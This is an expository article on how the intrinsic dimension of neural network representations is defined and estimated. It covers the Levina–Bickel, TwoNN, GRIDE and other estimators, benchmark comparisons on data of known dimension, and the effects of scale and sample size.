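# Intrinsic dimension and manifold structure of neural network representations across layers

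## What intrinsic dimension is and what it is measured on

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the points within a small region around any one of them. It can be far lower than the number of coordinates the points come with. Researchers apply the idea to artificial neural networks because a network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers at each stage of its computation, and the length of a list does not show how many independent ways such lists vary. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated the intrinsic dimension at successive stages of image classifiers. The lists had several hundred to several hundred thousand entries, but the estimates ranged from about ten to somewhat over a hundred, first rising and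 then falling through the network. Other groups have since found similar curves in language models. What the curves measure is now in dispute, because Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that in almost all common networks the true dimension cannot rise from one stage to the next.

### Layers, tokens and representations

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and computes a new one, typically by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights and applying a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The entries of the new vector are the activations of the layer's units, and the vector is the representation of the input at that layer. A network with twenty layers produces twenty representations of a single photograph. The number of entries in a representation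 is its ambient dimension, which some papers call the embedding dimension or extrinsic dimension.

In image classifiers, the ambient dimension changes with depth. Ansuini and colleagues studied several networks, including VGG-16, a convolutional network, where most layers slide small filters across the image. Its ambient dimension is 150,528 at the input, 802,816 after the first pooling layer (which shrinks the grid of positions), and 4,096 in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

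Language models are mostly transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a vector of fixed length. Every layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and the running sum from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes the layers as reading from this stream and writing to it, and notes that the ambient dimension stays the same after every layer, which makes comparisons between layers more reliable than in convolutional networks. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared five language models,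 each with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. They took the representation at a layer to be the content of the stream after that layer's attention and MLP steps.

A representation is a point in a space with, say, 4,096 axes, and a single point has no dimension worth estimating. So researchers feed in many inputs, record the representation of each at one layer, and estimate the dimension of the resulting point cloud. They then repeat this at the next layer.

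### A circle in three-dimensional space

Each point on a thin ring hanging at a tilt in a room has three coordinates, so the ring's ambient dimension is 3. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle around the ring, fixes a point's position. Its linear dimension, which counts straight directions, is 2, because the smallest flat space that contains the ring is a plane.

The ring is a one-dimensional manifold. A manifold of dimension *d* is a set that looks like flat *d*-dimensional space around each of its points, though it may curve or close on itself as a whole. Any short piece of the ring looks like a piece of a line, just as a small patch of a sphere looks like a piece of a plane. The definition of intrinsic dimension includes the word "locally" because one angle can smoothly label any short arc but not the full ring, where it has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0. A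 smooth description of the entire ring takes two coordinates. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) allows for this by noting that a method which compresses data into fewer coordinates may have to keep more of them than the intrinsic dimension.

Real activations do not lie on a shape as clean as a thin ring, so Ansuini and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the minimal number of coordinates that describe the points "without significant information loss". Under this definition, the dimension can depend on scale. For example, a ring of fuzzy wire looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. Mathematicians take the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods, but estimators, most of which use the distances between neighbouring points, have only a finite sample and stop well short of that limit.

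### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis is the standard way to find a linear dimension. It takes the covariance matrix of the cloud, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and derives from it a set of perpendicular directions called the principal components. The first is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the matrix. For points spread evenly around the ring, two eigenvalues are equal and the third is zero.

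With real data the eigenvalues usually shrink gradually and few are exactly zero, so a rule has to decide how many of them count. Ansuini and colleagues count the components that together hold 90% of the variance. The other common rule is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If a point cloud's covariance eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, its participation ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. The 90% rule gives 3 for the same cloud, because the first two components account for only 83% of the variance.

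Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly *D*. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the strict count to *D* + 1 but hardly changes the ratio. Chun and colleagues also cite an earlier result that if the participation ratio is 30, for example, the 30 largest eigenvalues typically explain 70–80% of the variance. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes the ratio for weight matrices as well as hidden activations.

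The participation ratio, a linear measure of dimension, can be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. The ring has a participation ratio of 2 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. A solid, cigar-shaped cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 also has a participation ratio of 2, but its intrinsic dimension is 3 because it fills three-dimensional space. The participation ratio gives less weight to directions in which the cloud is thin, whereas intrinsic dimension counts thin and wide directions equally, provided that the points still vary along them at the scale under study.

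Linear and intrinsic dimension nearly agree in small regions. Points spread evenly over a sixth of the ring have a participation ratio of about 1.04, because such a short arc is nearly straight. Chun and colleagues use this to estimate dimension locally, computing a corrected participation ratio for the points inside each of many small balls and averaging the results. Over a whole cloud of real representations, the two dimensions can differ widely. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to reach 90% of the variance but estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18.

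### The manifold hypothesis

Interest in low intrinsic dimension comes from a puzzle about learning. Sampling an unknown function at ten values along each axis takes 10 samples with one axis, 1,000 with three and 10²⁰ with twenty. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the dimension of the space, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Yet networks learn to classify photographs made up of 150,528 numbers each, even though this rule suggests the task should be hopeless.

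The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data such as images, speech and text lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension, so a learner has to deal with only the few directions in which the data vary. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), attribute this structure mostly to physical constraints. For example, pictures of one object under changing light and camera positions form a low-dimensional set, because a few numbers describing the lamp and the camera determine the entire picture. Ansuini and colleagues used a set of 1,440 images that is close to this ideal case. It shows 40 computer-generated objects in 36 views each, which differ only by rotation, sideways shift and size. At the fourth pooling layer of a VGG-16 adapted to these images, their representations had an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 19 in an ambient space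 of 100,352 dimensions.

Schulte and Rügamer note that many researchers credit the manifold hypothesis with part of the success of deep learning, and that its validity is still under debate. They also describe a looser version, the union of manifolds, in which the data fall into several disconnected pieces. Brown and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this version in common image datasets. Each class of images seemed to lie on its own piece, and the estimated dimension varied between classes. If so, an image dataset has a separate intrinsic dimension for each piece rather than a single one overall. The original hypothesis is about data, so testing either version on the representations inside a network is a separate matter.

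### Which points go into the cloud

An image classifier gives one point per image at each layer, and the researcher only has to decide which images to use. For their curves across layers, Ansuini and colleagues took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about a thousand categories, estimated the intrinsic dimension for each category and averaged the seven estimates. For the last hidden layer they also pooled some 2,000 images from all categories. The single-category estimates measure how many ways pictures of the same kind of thing differ after the network has processed them. The pooled estimate mostly reflects how the categories lie relative to one another, because with roughly two images per category, almost all of a point's neighbours belong to other categories.

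A text has one vector per token at each layer, so researchers must also choose which of these vectors to use. The most common choice is to keep only the last. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that attention in these models reaches only backwards, to preceding tokens. Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the final vector contains information about the whole text, and add that the model predicts the next token from it. They sampled 50,000 stretches of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and split them into sets of 10,000, so each cloud has 10,000 points, one per text. The stretches may break off mid-sentence. Such a cloud shows how the model's state just before a prediction varies across the texts of a corpus.

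Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all positions instead. They studied protein models, whose tokens are amino acids, and image transformers, whose tokens are colours. Their sequences differed in length, and averaging turns each one into a single point of the same size, so the distance between any two can be computed. The last position also has no special role in the protein models, which were trained to fill in hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Their cloud for a standard protein dataset had 25,299 points. The average weighs all positions equally, so the cloud's dimension describes the overall character of the sequences.

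Intrinsic dimension can also be measured within a single text. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, took 2,244 texts, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens, and treated the 1,024 vectors of one text at one layer as a separate cloud. They did this because attention lets the tokens of a text affect one another, so a layer transforms the whole cloud, which a study of last tokens does not show. They consider the estimates reliable only for texts of about 500 tokens or more. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) collects the vectors at the position of prediction while a model writes solutions to 50 school-level arithmetic problems, with at most 30 generated tokens for each. The resulting cloud of up to 1,500 points mixes the steps within one solution with the differences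 between problems.

The choice of point cloud can reverse a finding. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text, the intrinsic dimension of its token cloud rose. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens across a whole corpus before cutting out their texts, the dimension of the last-token cloud fell in the middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the clouds, because the last tokens of many unrelated texts share little meaning and give a dimension of around 40, while the tokens of a single text share a subject and give around 10. This explains the gap between 40 and 10 more directly than it explains the opposite effects of shuffling, and the two groups also shuffled differently.

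The term "intrinsic dimension" is also used for a different quantity, which concerns a network's weights rather than its activations. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a random subspace of the weights and looked for the smallest one in which the network still reached 90% of its normal performance. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights, this subspace had about 750 dimensions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) develops the theory of this measure. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models and found, according to Cheng and colleagues, that a low intrinsic dimension of the parameters makes a model easier to adapt to a new task by further training.

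## How the dimension is estimated

Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how quickly a point's neighbours accumulate with distance. If the points lie along a thin thread, doubling the radius of a ball centred on one of them doubles the number of other points inside it. On a sheet the count goes up fourfold, and in a solid eightfold. In general, the count grows in proportion to *r* to the power *d*, where *r* is the radius and *d* is the intrinsic dimension. This rule needs only the distances between points, however many coordinates they have, which is convenient when they have thousands.

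Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, write the rule for a cloud of *N* points as

k / (N − 1) ≈ f · V_d · r_k^d

Here r_k is the distance from the centre to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, *f* is the density of points around the centre, and V_d is the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. Nobody knows the density in advance, but it cancels when one compares the counts *n* at two radii:

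n(r₂) / n(r₁) ≈ (r₂ / r₁)^d

Suppose a point has 12 neighbours within a distance of 1.0 and 50 within 1.2. Then *d* is about ln(50/12) / ln(1.2), or 7.8.

The rule holds only if the part of the cloud inside the ball is nearly flat and the density there is nearly constant. Both conditions are easier to meet in a smaller ball, so mathematicians define the pointwise dimension at *x* as the limit of ln μ(B(x,r)) / ln r as *r* goes to zero. Here μ(B(x,r)) is the probability that a random point of the distribution falls in the ball of radius *r* around *x*. Schulte and Rügamer show that the three estimators most common in work on neural networks (Levina–Bickel, TwoNN and GRIDE) all estimate this limit. Other definitions of dimension exist, but they all give the same number on a smooth manifold (Binnie and colleagues; Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic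 Dimension Estimators*).

Strictly, a finite sample has no intrinsic dimension, because a wiggly enough curve can pass through every point and make the data one-dimensional. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the distribution behind the points has a dimension, and that estimating it requires some limit on how sharply the underlying shape may bend. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux report a 2019 result by Kim and colleagues that, for compact manifolds of bounded curvature, the worst-case probability that the best possible estimator returns the wrong dimension falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the result leaves the constants in the exponent open and assumes that the points lie exactly on the manifold, so it offers little guidance on whether 10,000 noisy activations are enough.

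### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Levina and Bickel (2004) turned the growth rule into a probability model and estimated *d* as the value that makes the observed distances most likely. They modeled the points as a Poisson process, the standard description of points scattered at random with constant density. The number of points in any region then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to the region's volume, and counts in non-overlapping regions are independent.

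Moving outward from a point *x*, one meets neighbours at the rate

λ(r) = ρ · V_d · d · r^(d−1)

where ρ is the expected number of points per unit of volume. This is the derivative of ρ · V_d · r^d, the expected count within *r*. If *n* neighbours turn up within radius *R*, at distances r₁ to r_n, the log-likelihood of seeing them there is the sum of ln λ at those distances minus the total expected count:

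L = n ln(ρ V_d) + n ln d + (d − 1) Σ ln r_j − ρ V_d R^d

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρ V_d R^d = n, so the best density is the one whose expected count matches the observed count. With that value in place, the terms containing V_d disappear, and setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero leaves

1/d = (1/n) Σ ln(R / r_j)

In practice *R* is usually the distance to the *k*-th neighbour, which leaves k − 1 neighbours strictly inside:

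d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

A random point in a *d*-dimensional ball falls within a fraction *s* of the radius with probability s^d. In high dimension this probability is tiny unless *s* is close to 1, so nearly all neighbours lie near the edge of the ball and the logarithms in the formula are small. Their average is 1/*d*, so the estimator takes the reciprocal of that average to estimate *d*.

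The estimate at a single point is rough. Dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes the bias for large samples, and the variance is then d²/(k − 3). With a true dimension of 20 and 12 neighbours, the standard deviation is 20/3, or nearly 7. Estimates from many points therefore have to be combined, and Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average.

MacKay and Ghahramani (2005) objected that taking the ordinary mean of the local estimates does not follow from the model. If every point shares one dimension, the likelihoods of the separate points multiply, and the value that maximizes the product is the harmonic mean, found by averaging the values of 1/*d* and inverting the result. Local estimates of 5 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 12.5 and a harmonic mean of 8. The choice matters most for small *k*, because a point's few neighbours are occasionally at almost equal distances, which makes its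 local estimate enormous. A handful of such points can dominate an ordinary mean. Binnie and colleagues tried both means on 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional shapes, a sphere and the set of rotations of four-dimensional space. With the ordinary mean, the estimates diverged as *k* became small, and the harmonic mean largely prevented this.

The product of likelihoods treats the points as independent, but nearby points are not, since they share many neighbours. Levina and Bickel argued that the variance of the combined estimate should still shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, because for a fixed *k* the cloud contains about *N*/*k* nearly independent groups of points.

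### TwoNN

The assumption of constant density is safer in smaller neighbourhoods. Facco and colleagues (2017) made the neighbourhood as small as possible in their method, TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"). For each point, TwoNN computes only the ratio *m* of the distance to its second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest. This ratio is always at least 1.

Its distribution follows from the same argument about balls. Given the second neighbour's distance r₂, the first neighbour lies at random somewhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds *m* when the first neighbour lies within r₂/*m* of the centre, and the probability of that is m^(−d). Differentiating gives the density of the ratio, which statisticians know as a Pareto distribution:

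p(m) = d · m^(−(d+1))

Neither the density of points nor the volume V_d appears in it, so *d* is the only unknown. For *N* points the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln mᵢ, and it is largest at

d̂ = N / Σ ln mᵢ

This is the Levina–Bickel estimator with k = 2 and the harmonic mean. Suppose five points have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.35. The logarithms are 0.020, 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.300, and they sum to 0.646. The estimate is the number of points, N = 5, divided by this sum, or about 7.7. On average, this formula overestimates the dimension by a factor of N/(N − 1). Replacing N by N − 1 removes the bias and gives 4/0.646, or about 6.2. With thousands of points the correction is negligible.

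Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension by fitting a line. Since the share of ratios above *m* is m^(−d), plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln m, where *F* is the share of ratios up to *m*, should give a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. In the example, the fit has to leave out the largest ratio, because *F* is 1 there and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The least-squares slope through the other four is about 9.1. Three reasonable procedures thus give 6.2, 7.7 and 9.1 for the same five points, mainly showing that five points are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of the maximum-likelihood version is roughly d/√N, which is 3.5 for the five points and 0.2 for 10,000 points with a dimension of 20. Facco and colleagues also recommend discarding the largest ratios before fitting, because that end of the curve is the noisiest. The plot can also be used to check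 the model, since a clearly bent line means that the assumptions fail.

The median ratio m of the second-neighbour distance to the first satisfies m^(−d) = 1/2, where d is the intrinsic dimension, so m = 2^(1/d). The median is 2 on a curve (d = 1), 1.072 for d = 10, 1.035 for d = 20, 1.014 for d = 50 and 1.007 for d = 100. Distinguishing 50 dimensions from 100 therefore depends on differences of less than one per cent in the distances. If a departure from the model increases the ratios even slightly, a high estimate falls by a large amount, and estimates of high dimensions are too low in practice.

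The tiny neighbourhoods also make TwoNN sensitive to noise. Real measurements scatter slightly in every direction around the shape they follow, and if the nearest neighbours are closer than the width of this scatter, the estimate describes the noise. Facco and colleagues dealt with this by decimation, running the estimator on the entire cloud, then on a random half, a quarter and so on. Thinning the cloud moves the remaining neighbours further apart, and the dimension to report is the value at which the estimate stays level as the cloud shrinks. However, the estimates at larger scales use fewer and fewer points.

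### GRIDE

Denti and colleagues (2022) developed GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), which estimates the dimension at larger scales without discarding data. It compares the distances from each point to more remote neighbours, typically the *k*-th and the 2*k*-th. Doimo, a co-author of that paper, derives the method in detail in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025).

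The derivation rests on the shells between successive neighbours. Around a given point, take the ball out to the first neighbour, then the shell between the first and second neighbours, and so on. In a Poisson process the volumes of these regions are independent, and each follows the same exponential distribution. The first *k* volumes add up to V_d · r_k^d. The next *k* add up to V_d · (r_2k^d − r_k^d). If *m* now stands for r_2k / r_k, the second sum divided by the first is m^d − 1. Both sums have the same known distribution, the unknown density cancels in the quotient, and a change of variable gives

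p(m) = d · (m^d − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k,k) · m^((2k−1)d + 1) ]

where B(k,k) is the beta function, equal to ((k−1)!)² / (2k−1)!. For k = 1 the bracket raised to the power zero is 1, B(1,1) is 1, and the exponent in the denominator becomes d + 1. What remains is d · m^(−(d+1)), the TwoNN density.

The two sums have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger, and the median of m^d is 2 for every *k*. The median ratio is therefore still 2^(1/d). Increasing *k* only narrows the spread around this value, so the distributions for different dimensions overlap less and a single ratio gives more information about the dimension than it does in TwoNN.

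To estimate *d*, one multiplies the densities over all *N* points and sets the derivative of the logarithm to zero:

N/d + (k−1) Σ [ mᵢ^d ln mᵢ / (mᵢ^d − 1) ] − (2k−1) Σ ln mᵢ = 0

With *k* = 1 the middle term vanishes and the solution is again N / Σ ln mᵢ. For larger *k* there is no closed-form solution, but the log-likelihood has a single peak. Doimo finds the peak by bisection, starting from the interval between 0.001 and 1,000.

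The user then repeats the estimate for the neighbour pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and so on, often up to (64, 128) or beyond, and plots the estimates against neighbourhood size. The intrinsic dimension to report is the value at a plateau, a range of sizes over which the estimate barely changes. Doimo tested this on 32,000 points spread evenly in cubes of known dimension. For the two-dimensional cube, the estimate was 1.97 with the pair (1, 2) and 1.98 with (16, 32), a clear plateau close to the true value. For the 50-dimensional cube, it fell from 34 to 30 between the same two pairs, well below the true value.

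Tests on noisy data show GRIDE's advantage over decimation. Doimo scattered 20,000 points along a spiral in the plane and added a little random noise to both coordinates. The cloud is two-dimensional at distances below the size of the noise and one-dimensional from about ten times that size upwards. Between these scales, TwoNN with decimation still indicated two dimensions when the average neighbour distance was four times the noise, whereas GRIDE already indicated one at about three times. In another test, with 16,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions, GRIDE's estimate had fallen to 1.006 at a neighbourhood size where TwoNN gave 1.3 and the Levina–Bickel estimator 1.48.

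A plateau does not always appear. TwoNN produced none on a noisy two-dimensional bell-shaped cloud. Researchers who study neural networks often choose neighbour pairs by convention instead of finding a plateau, so the dimension they report partly reflects that choice. Doimo compared the layers of ResNet152, an image classifier, using only the second and fourth neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer averaged six pairs, from (1, 2) to (32, 64), in their study of language models.

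The confidence intervals also need caution, because they narrow as *k* grows even though larger neighbourhoods violate the Poisson assumption more. For a two-dimensional cloud with *k* = 256, Doimo obtained 1.930 ± 0.001, an interval that excludes the true value of 2. Overlap between neighbourhoods probably helps make the interval too narrow. Denti and colleagues proved that the ratios are independent when they come from separate neighbourhoods, but neighbourhoods of 512 points in the same cloud overlap heavily, and the likelihood still treats every ratio as independent. Doimo advises comparing the observed distribution of the ratios with the theoretical one, which reveals a grossly wrong fit but does not correct the interval.

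### Other families of estimators

The estimators above fit a probability distribution to distances around each point. Several alternatives also treat the point cloud as locally flat but measure something else.

The correlation dimension comes from the study of chaotic systems, where Grassberger and Procaccia proposed it in 1983. Let C(r) be the share of all pairs of points that lie within distance *r* of each other. For small *r* it grows as r^d, so the estimate is the slope of ln C(r) between two radii:

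d ≈ [ln C(r₂) − ln C(r₁)] / [ln r₂ − ln r₁]

The method takes a few lines of code, and both radii can be set larger than the scale of the noise. Of the methods tested by Binnie and colleagues, it was the least affected by noise in all coordinates. However, it adds up the counts from all balls before taking the slope, so crowded regions weigh more than sparse ones, and the result reflects how the points are distributed as well as the shape they lie on. The user also has to choose the radii.

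Local principal component analysis applies the linear method of the previous section to small neighbourhoods, where linear and intrinsic dimension nearly agree. For each point, it computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the *k* nearest neighbours and counts the large ones. The estimates vary little from sample to sample and, unlike those from methods based on distances alone, can never exceed the number of coordinates in the data. It is difficult to choose the cut-off for a large eigenvalue. Binnie and colleagues tested eight cut-off rules on 5,000 points from a curved six-dimensional shape in 36 coordinates, using 80 neighbours per point, and got estimates from 5.3 to 11.1. Counting every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest gave 11.1, while counting as many as it takes to cover 95% of the variance gave 5.9. The corrected participation ratio of Chun and colleagues needs no cut-off.

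The number of neighbours also caps the estimate. The covariance matrix of *k* neighbours has at most *k* nonzero eigenvalues, so local principal component analysis cannot return a dimension above *k*. Binnie and colleagues call such limits "throttling" and found far more severe cases. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2015) designed an estimator for data that identify each point's neighbours but give no distances. It needs about 19 neighbours per point to return the correct dimension when that dimension is two, 528 when it is twenty, and about 10¹⁴ when it is two hundred.

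The persistent-homology dimension uses the connections of the cloud as a whole. Imagine balls growing around all the points at the same speed. At first every point is a separate piece, and pieces merge as their balls touch, until one remains. Persistent homology is a branch of topology that records at which scales such features appear and vanish. In this simplest case the distances at which pieces merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. Raise each edge length to a power α, smaller than the dimension, and add them up to get a total *E*. If *n* points fill a *d*-dimensional region of fixed size, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 edges, so the total grows as

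E ∝ n · n^(−α/d) = n^(1 − α/d)

The recipe is to draw random subsets of different sizes, compute *E* for each, and plot ln E against ln n. If *s* is the slope of the fitted line, then

d = α / (1 − s)

If α = 1 and the points lie on a sheet, quadrupling the number of points doubles the total length of the tree, so the slope is 1/2 and the formula gives a dimension of 2.

The method has few settings. Of the values of α that Binnie and colleagues tried, 0.5 worked best on every test dataset. With 1,000 points on spheres of dimension 2, 4 and 8, the method estimated 2.02, 4.02 and 7.69. The total length should be robust to a few outliers, because they do not change how fast it grows in large samples. In high dimension, however, the slope is close to 1, so small errors in it become large errors in *d*. With α = 1, a slope of 0.95 means 20 dimensions and a slope of 0.96 means 25. Noise in all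 coordinates makes the estimate too high. Building the tree from all pairwise distances is slow, but considering only links between near neighbours can speed it up.

Two further methods, DANCo and ESS, use angles. In high dimension two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the angles between the lines from a point to its neighbours carry information about *d*. DANCo compares these angles and the distances to neighbours with those in synthetic samples of known dimension, and chooses the dimension whose samples match best. ESS (expected simplex skewness) needs no synthetic data. It forms triangles from the centre of a neighbourhood and two of its points, and compares their areas with the areas they would have if the two sides meeting at the centre were perpendicular. The average ratio rises steadily towards 1 as the dimension increases, and ESS estimates *d* by comparing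 the observed average with a formula for the expected ratio in each dimension.

These methods all use one neighbourhood size for the entire cloud, although a size that suits a crowded region may be far too large for a sparse one. Di Noia and colleagues (2024) adapt the number of neighbours to the data before applying maximum likelihood. A related method, TLE, keeps neighbourhoods very small and compensates for the lack of data by using the distances among the neighbours as well as those to the centre. It assumes that the dimension changes little within a neighbourhood.

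Binary and other discrete data need different formulas. If each coordinate is 0 or 1 and the distance is the number of coordinates that differ, distances are whole numbers and ties are common. When a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, the ratio of their distances is exactly 1, which adds nothing to the sum of logarithms in TwoNN and pushes the estimate up. The number of lattice points in a ball of radius r is also not proportional to r^d when r is small. Macocco and colleagues (2023) therefore built an estimator on the volumes of balls in a lattice.

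### Comparisons on data of known dimension

Binnie and colleagues compared 13 estimators on a standard collection of synthetic shapes with dimensions from 1 to 70. They drew between 625 and 5,000 points from each shape, repeated every measurement on 20 random samples, and varied the settings of each estimator. The table shows average estimates from 5,000 points for four of the estimators. For each one, it uses the single setting with the smallest median error over the whole collection.

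| Shape | True dimension | Levina–Bickel | Persistent homology | Local PCA | DANCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved shape in 36 coordinates | 6 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| Uneven density in 40 coordinates | 10 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Curved shape in 72 coordinates | 12 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 16.9 |
| Flat, in 20 coordinates | 20 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Curved shape in 96 coordinates | 24 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
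| Hypercube | 70 | 39.9 | 41.6 | 55.0 | 71.0 |

The first two methods agree closely throughout, even where both are far from the true dimension, so agreement between estimators that rely on nearest distances is weak evidence that either is right. Binnie and colleagues also found that TwoNN and GRIDE gave similar estimates when GRIDE used its smallest neighbourhoods.

Local principal component analysis looks erratic, with three exact estimates and two near double the true value. It gave the right dimension almost every time when Binnie and colleagues chose the best setting separately for each shape, but this requires already knowing the answer, and they warn that tuning on benchmark data often overfits. DANCo's success with the hypercube needs a similar qualification, because DANCo calibrates itself on simple round shapes, and Binnie and colleagues caution that such corrections work only for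 data that resemble the calibration set.

No method did consistently well on the curved shapes, and few were reliable above about six dimensions. ESS performed best overall. It needed little tuning, worked with few points, varied little between samples and handled high dimensions, so Binnie and colleagues recommend comparing every new estimator with it. More data helped less than one might expect. For the flat 20-dimensional cloud, persistent homology estimated a dimension of 15.6 from 625 points and 15.7 from 5,000.

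These tests do not closely resemble neural network representations. The points have at most 96 coordinates, against 4,096 in a typical language model, and carry no noise unless the experimenters add it. Doimo's comparisons on real data are closer, but the true dimension of that data is not known. For 7,797 recordings of spoken letters, each with 617 measurements, GRIDE gave 17.2, TwoNN and DANCo 16.0, and ESS about 25. Earlier studies place the dimension between 16 and 22, so ESS, the best method on synthetic shapes, falls outside the accepted range. However, that range comes from other estimators and may share their errors. On 698 pictures of a face that vary in two directions of pose and one of lighting, where 3 is the natural answer, GRIDE and TwoNN both gave about 3.5 at small scales and ESS gave 5.8 at larger ones.

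### Software and running time

Two free Python libraries cover most of these methods. Scikit-dimension collects estimators from many research groups under a common interface and generates the benchmark's synthetic shapes. Binnie and colleagues added GRIDE, the persistent-homology dimension and several other estimators to it, along with the option to choose neighbourhoods by radius instead of number of neighbours. DADApy comes from the Trieste group that developed TwoNN and GRIDE, and Doimo wrote its intrinsic-dimension routines. DADApy also uses the distances between points to estimate the density of a point cloud and find clusters in it.

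Researchers studying neural networks favour TwoNN, GRIDE and Levina–Bickel partly because they are fast. On 50,000 small colour images, Doimo measured about 2 minutes for each of the three, 19 minutes for DANCo and 80 minutes for ESS. The fast methods spend nearly all their time computing the distances between all pairs of points, which takes time proportional to the number of coordinates and to the square of the number of points. Finding the peak of the GRIDE likelihood took another 0.28 seconds. To cover a full set of scales, GRIDE computes the distances only once, whereas TwoNN recomputes them for every thinned set of points, so GRIDE took half as long on the layers of ResNet152 with 90,000 images.

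A library's default settings affect the estimate. In scikit-dimension, two of the cut-off rules for local principal component analysis have a parameter with the same name and a default value of 0.05, but it is a fraction of the largest eigenvalue in one rule and of the total variance in the other. These two rules gave 11.1 and 5.9 for the six-dimensional shape. Binnie and colleagues advise running several estimators over a range of settings and reporting the spread.

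## Why estimates depend on scale, sample size and the choice of data

Estimators based on distances need neighbours that are close together, and in high dimension this takes far more points than are available in practice. Suppose 500 points are spread evenly in a cube with sides of length 1, and the cube is divided into 500 equal cells, with one point per cell on average. In two dimensions a cell has side 500^(−1/2), or about 0.04. In 100 dimensions it has side 500^(−1/100), or about 0.94, which is nearly the full width of the cube, so a point's nearest neighbours are not local. With 10,000 points the side is still 0.91, and shrinking it to one half would take 2¹⁰⁰ points, about 10³⁰.

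### Too few points

Neighbourhoods this large extend past the edge of the data. A ball of radius r around a point near a face of the cube reaches outside, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate is too low. In high dimension almost every point is near some face. The region within 0.05 of a face takes up 19% of a unit square, 88% of a 20-dimensional unit cube and 99.5% of a 50-dimensional one. Doimo attributes GRIDE's estimates of 30 to 34 for a 50-dimensional cube to this effect.

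In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) removed the edges of a 14-dimensional cube by measuring distances as if its opposite faces were joined, so that a point near one face counts as close to points near the opposite face. TwoNN then estimated the dimension as 14.09 from only 2,500 points, which supports the explanation that edges distort the estimates.

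Schulte and Rügamer measured how far estimates fall below the true dimension in point clouds that have an edge. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from solid balls of increasing dimension, with 20 samples for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator with *k* = 20 neighbours. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and other choices of *k* did not remove the gap. When they fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates, the estimates hardly changed, so the shortfall depends on the dimension of the cloud and not on the length of the vectors.

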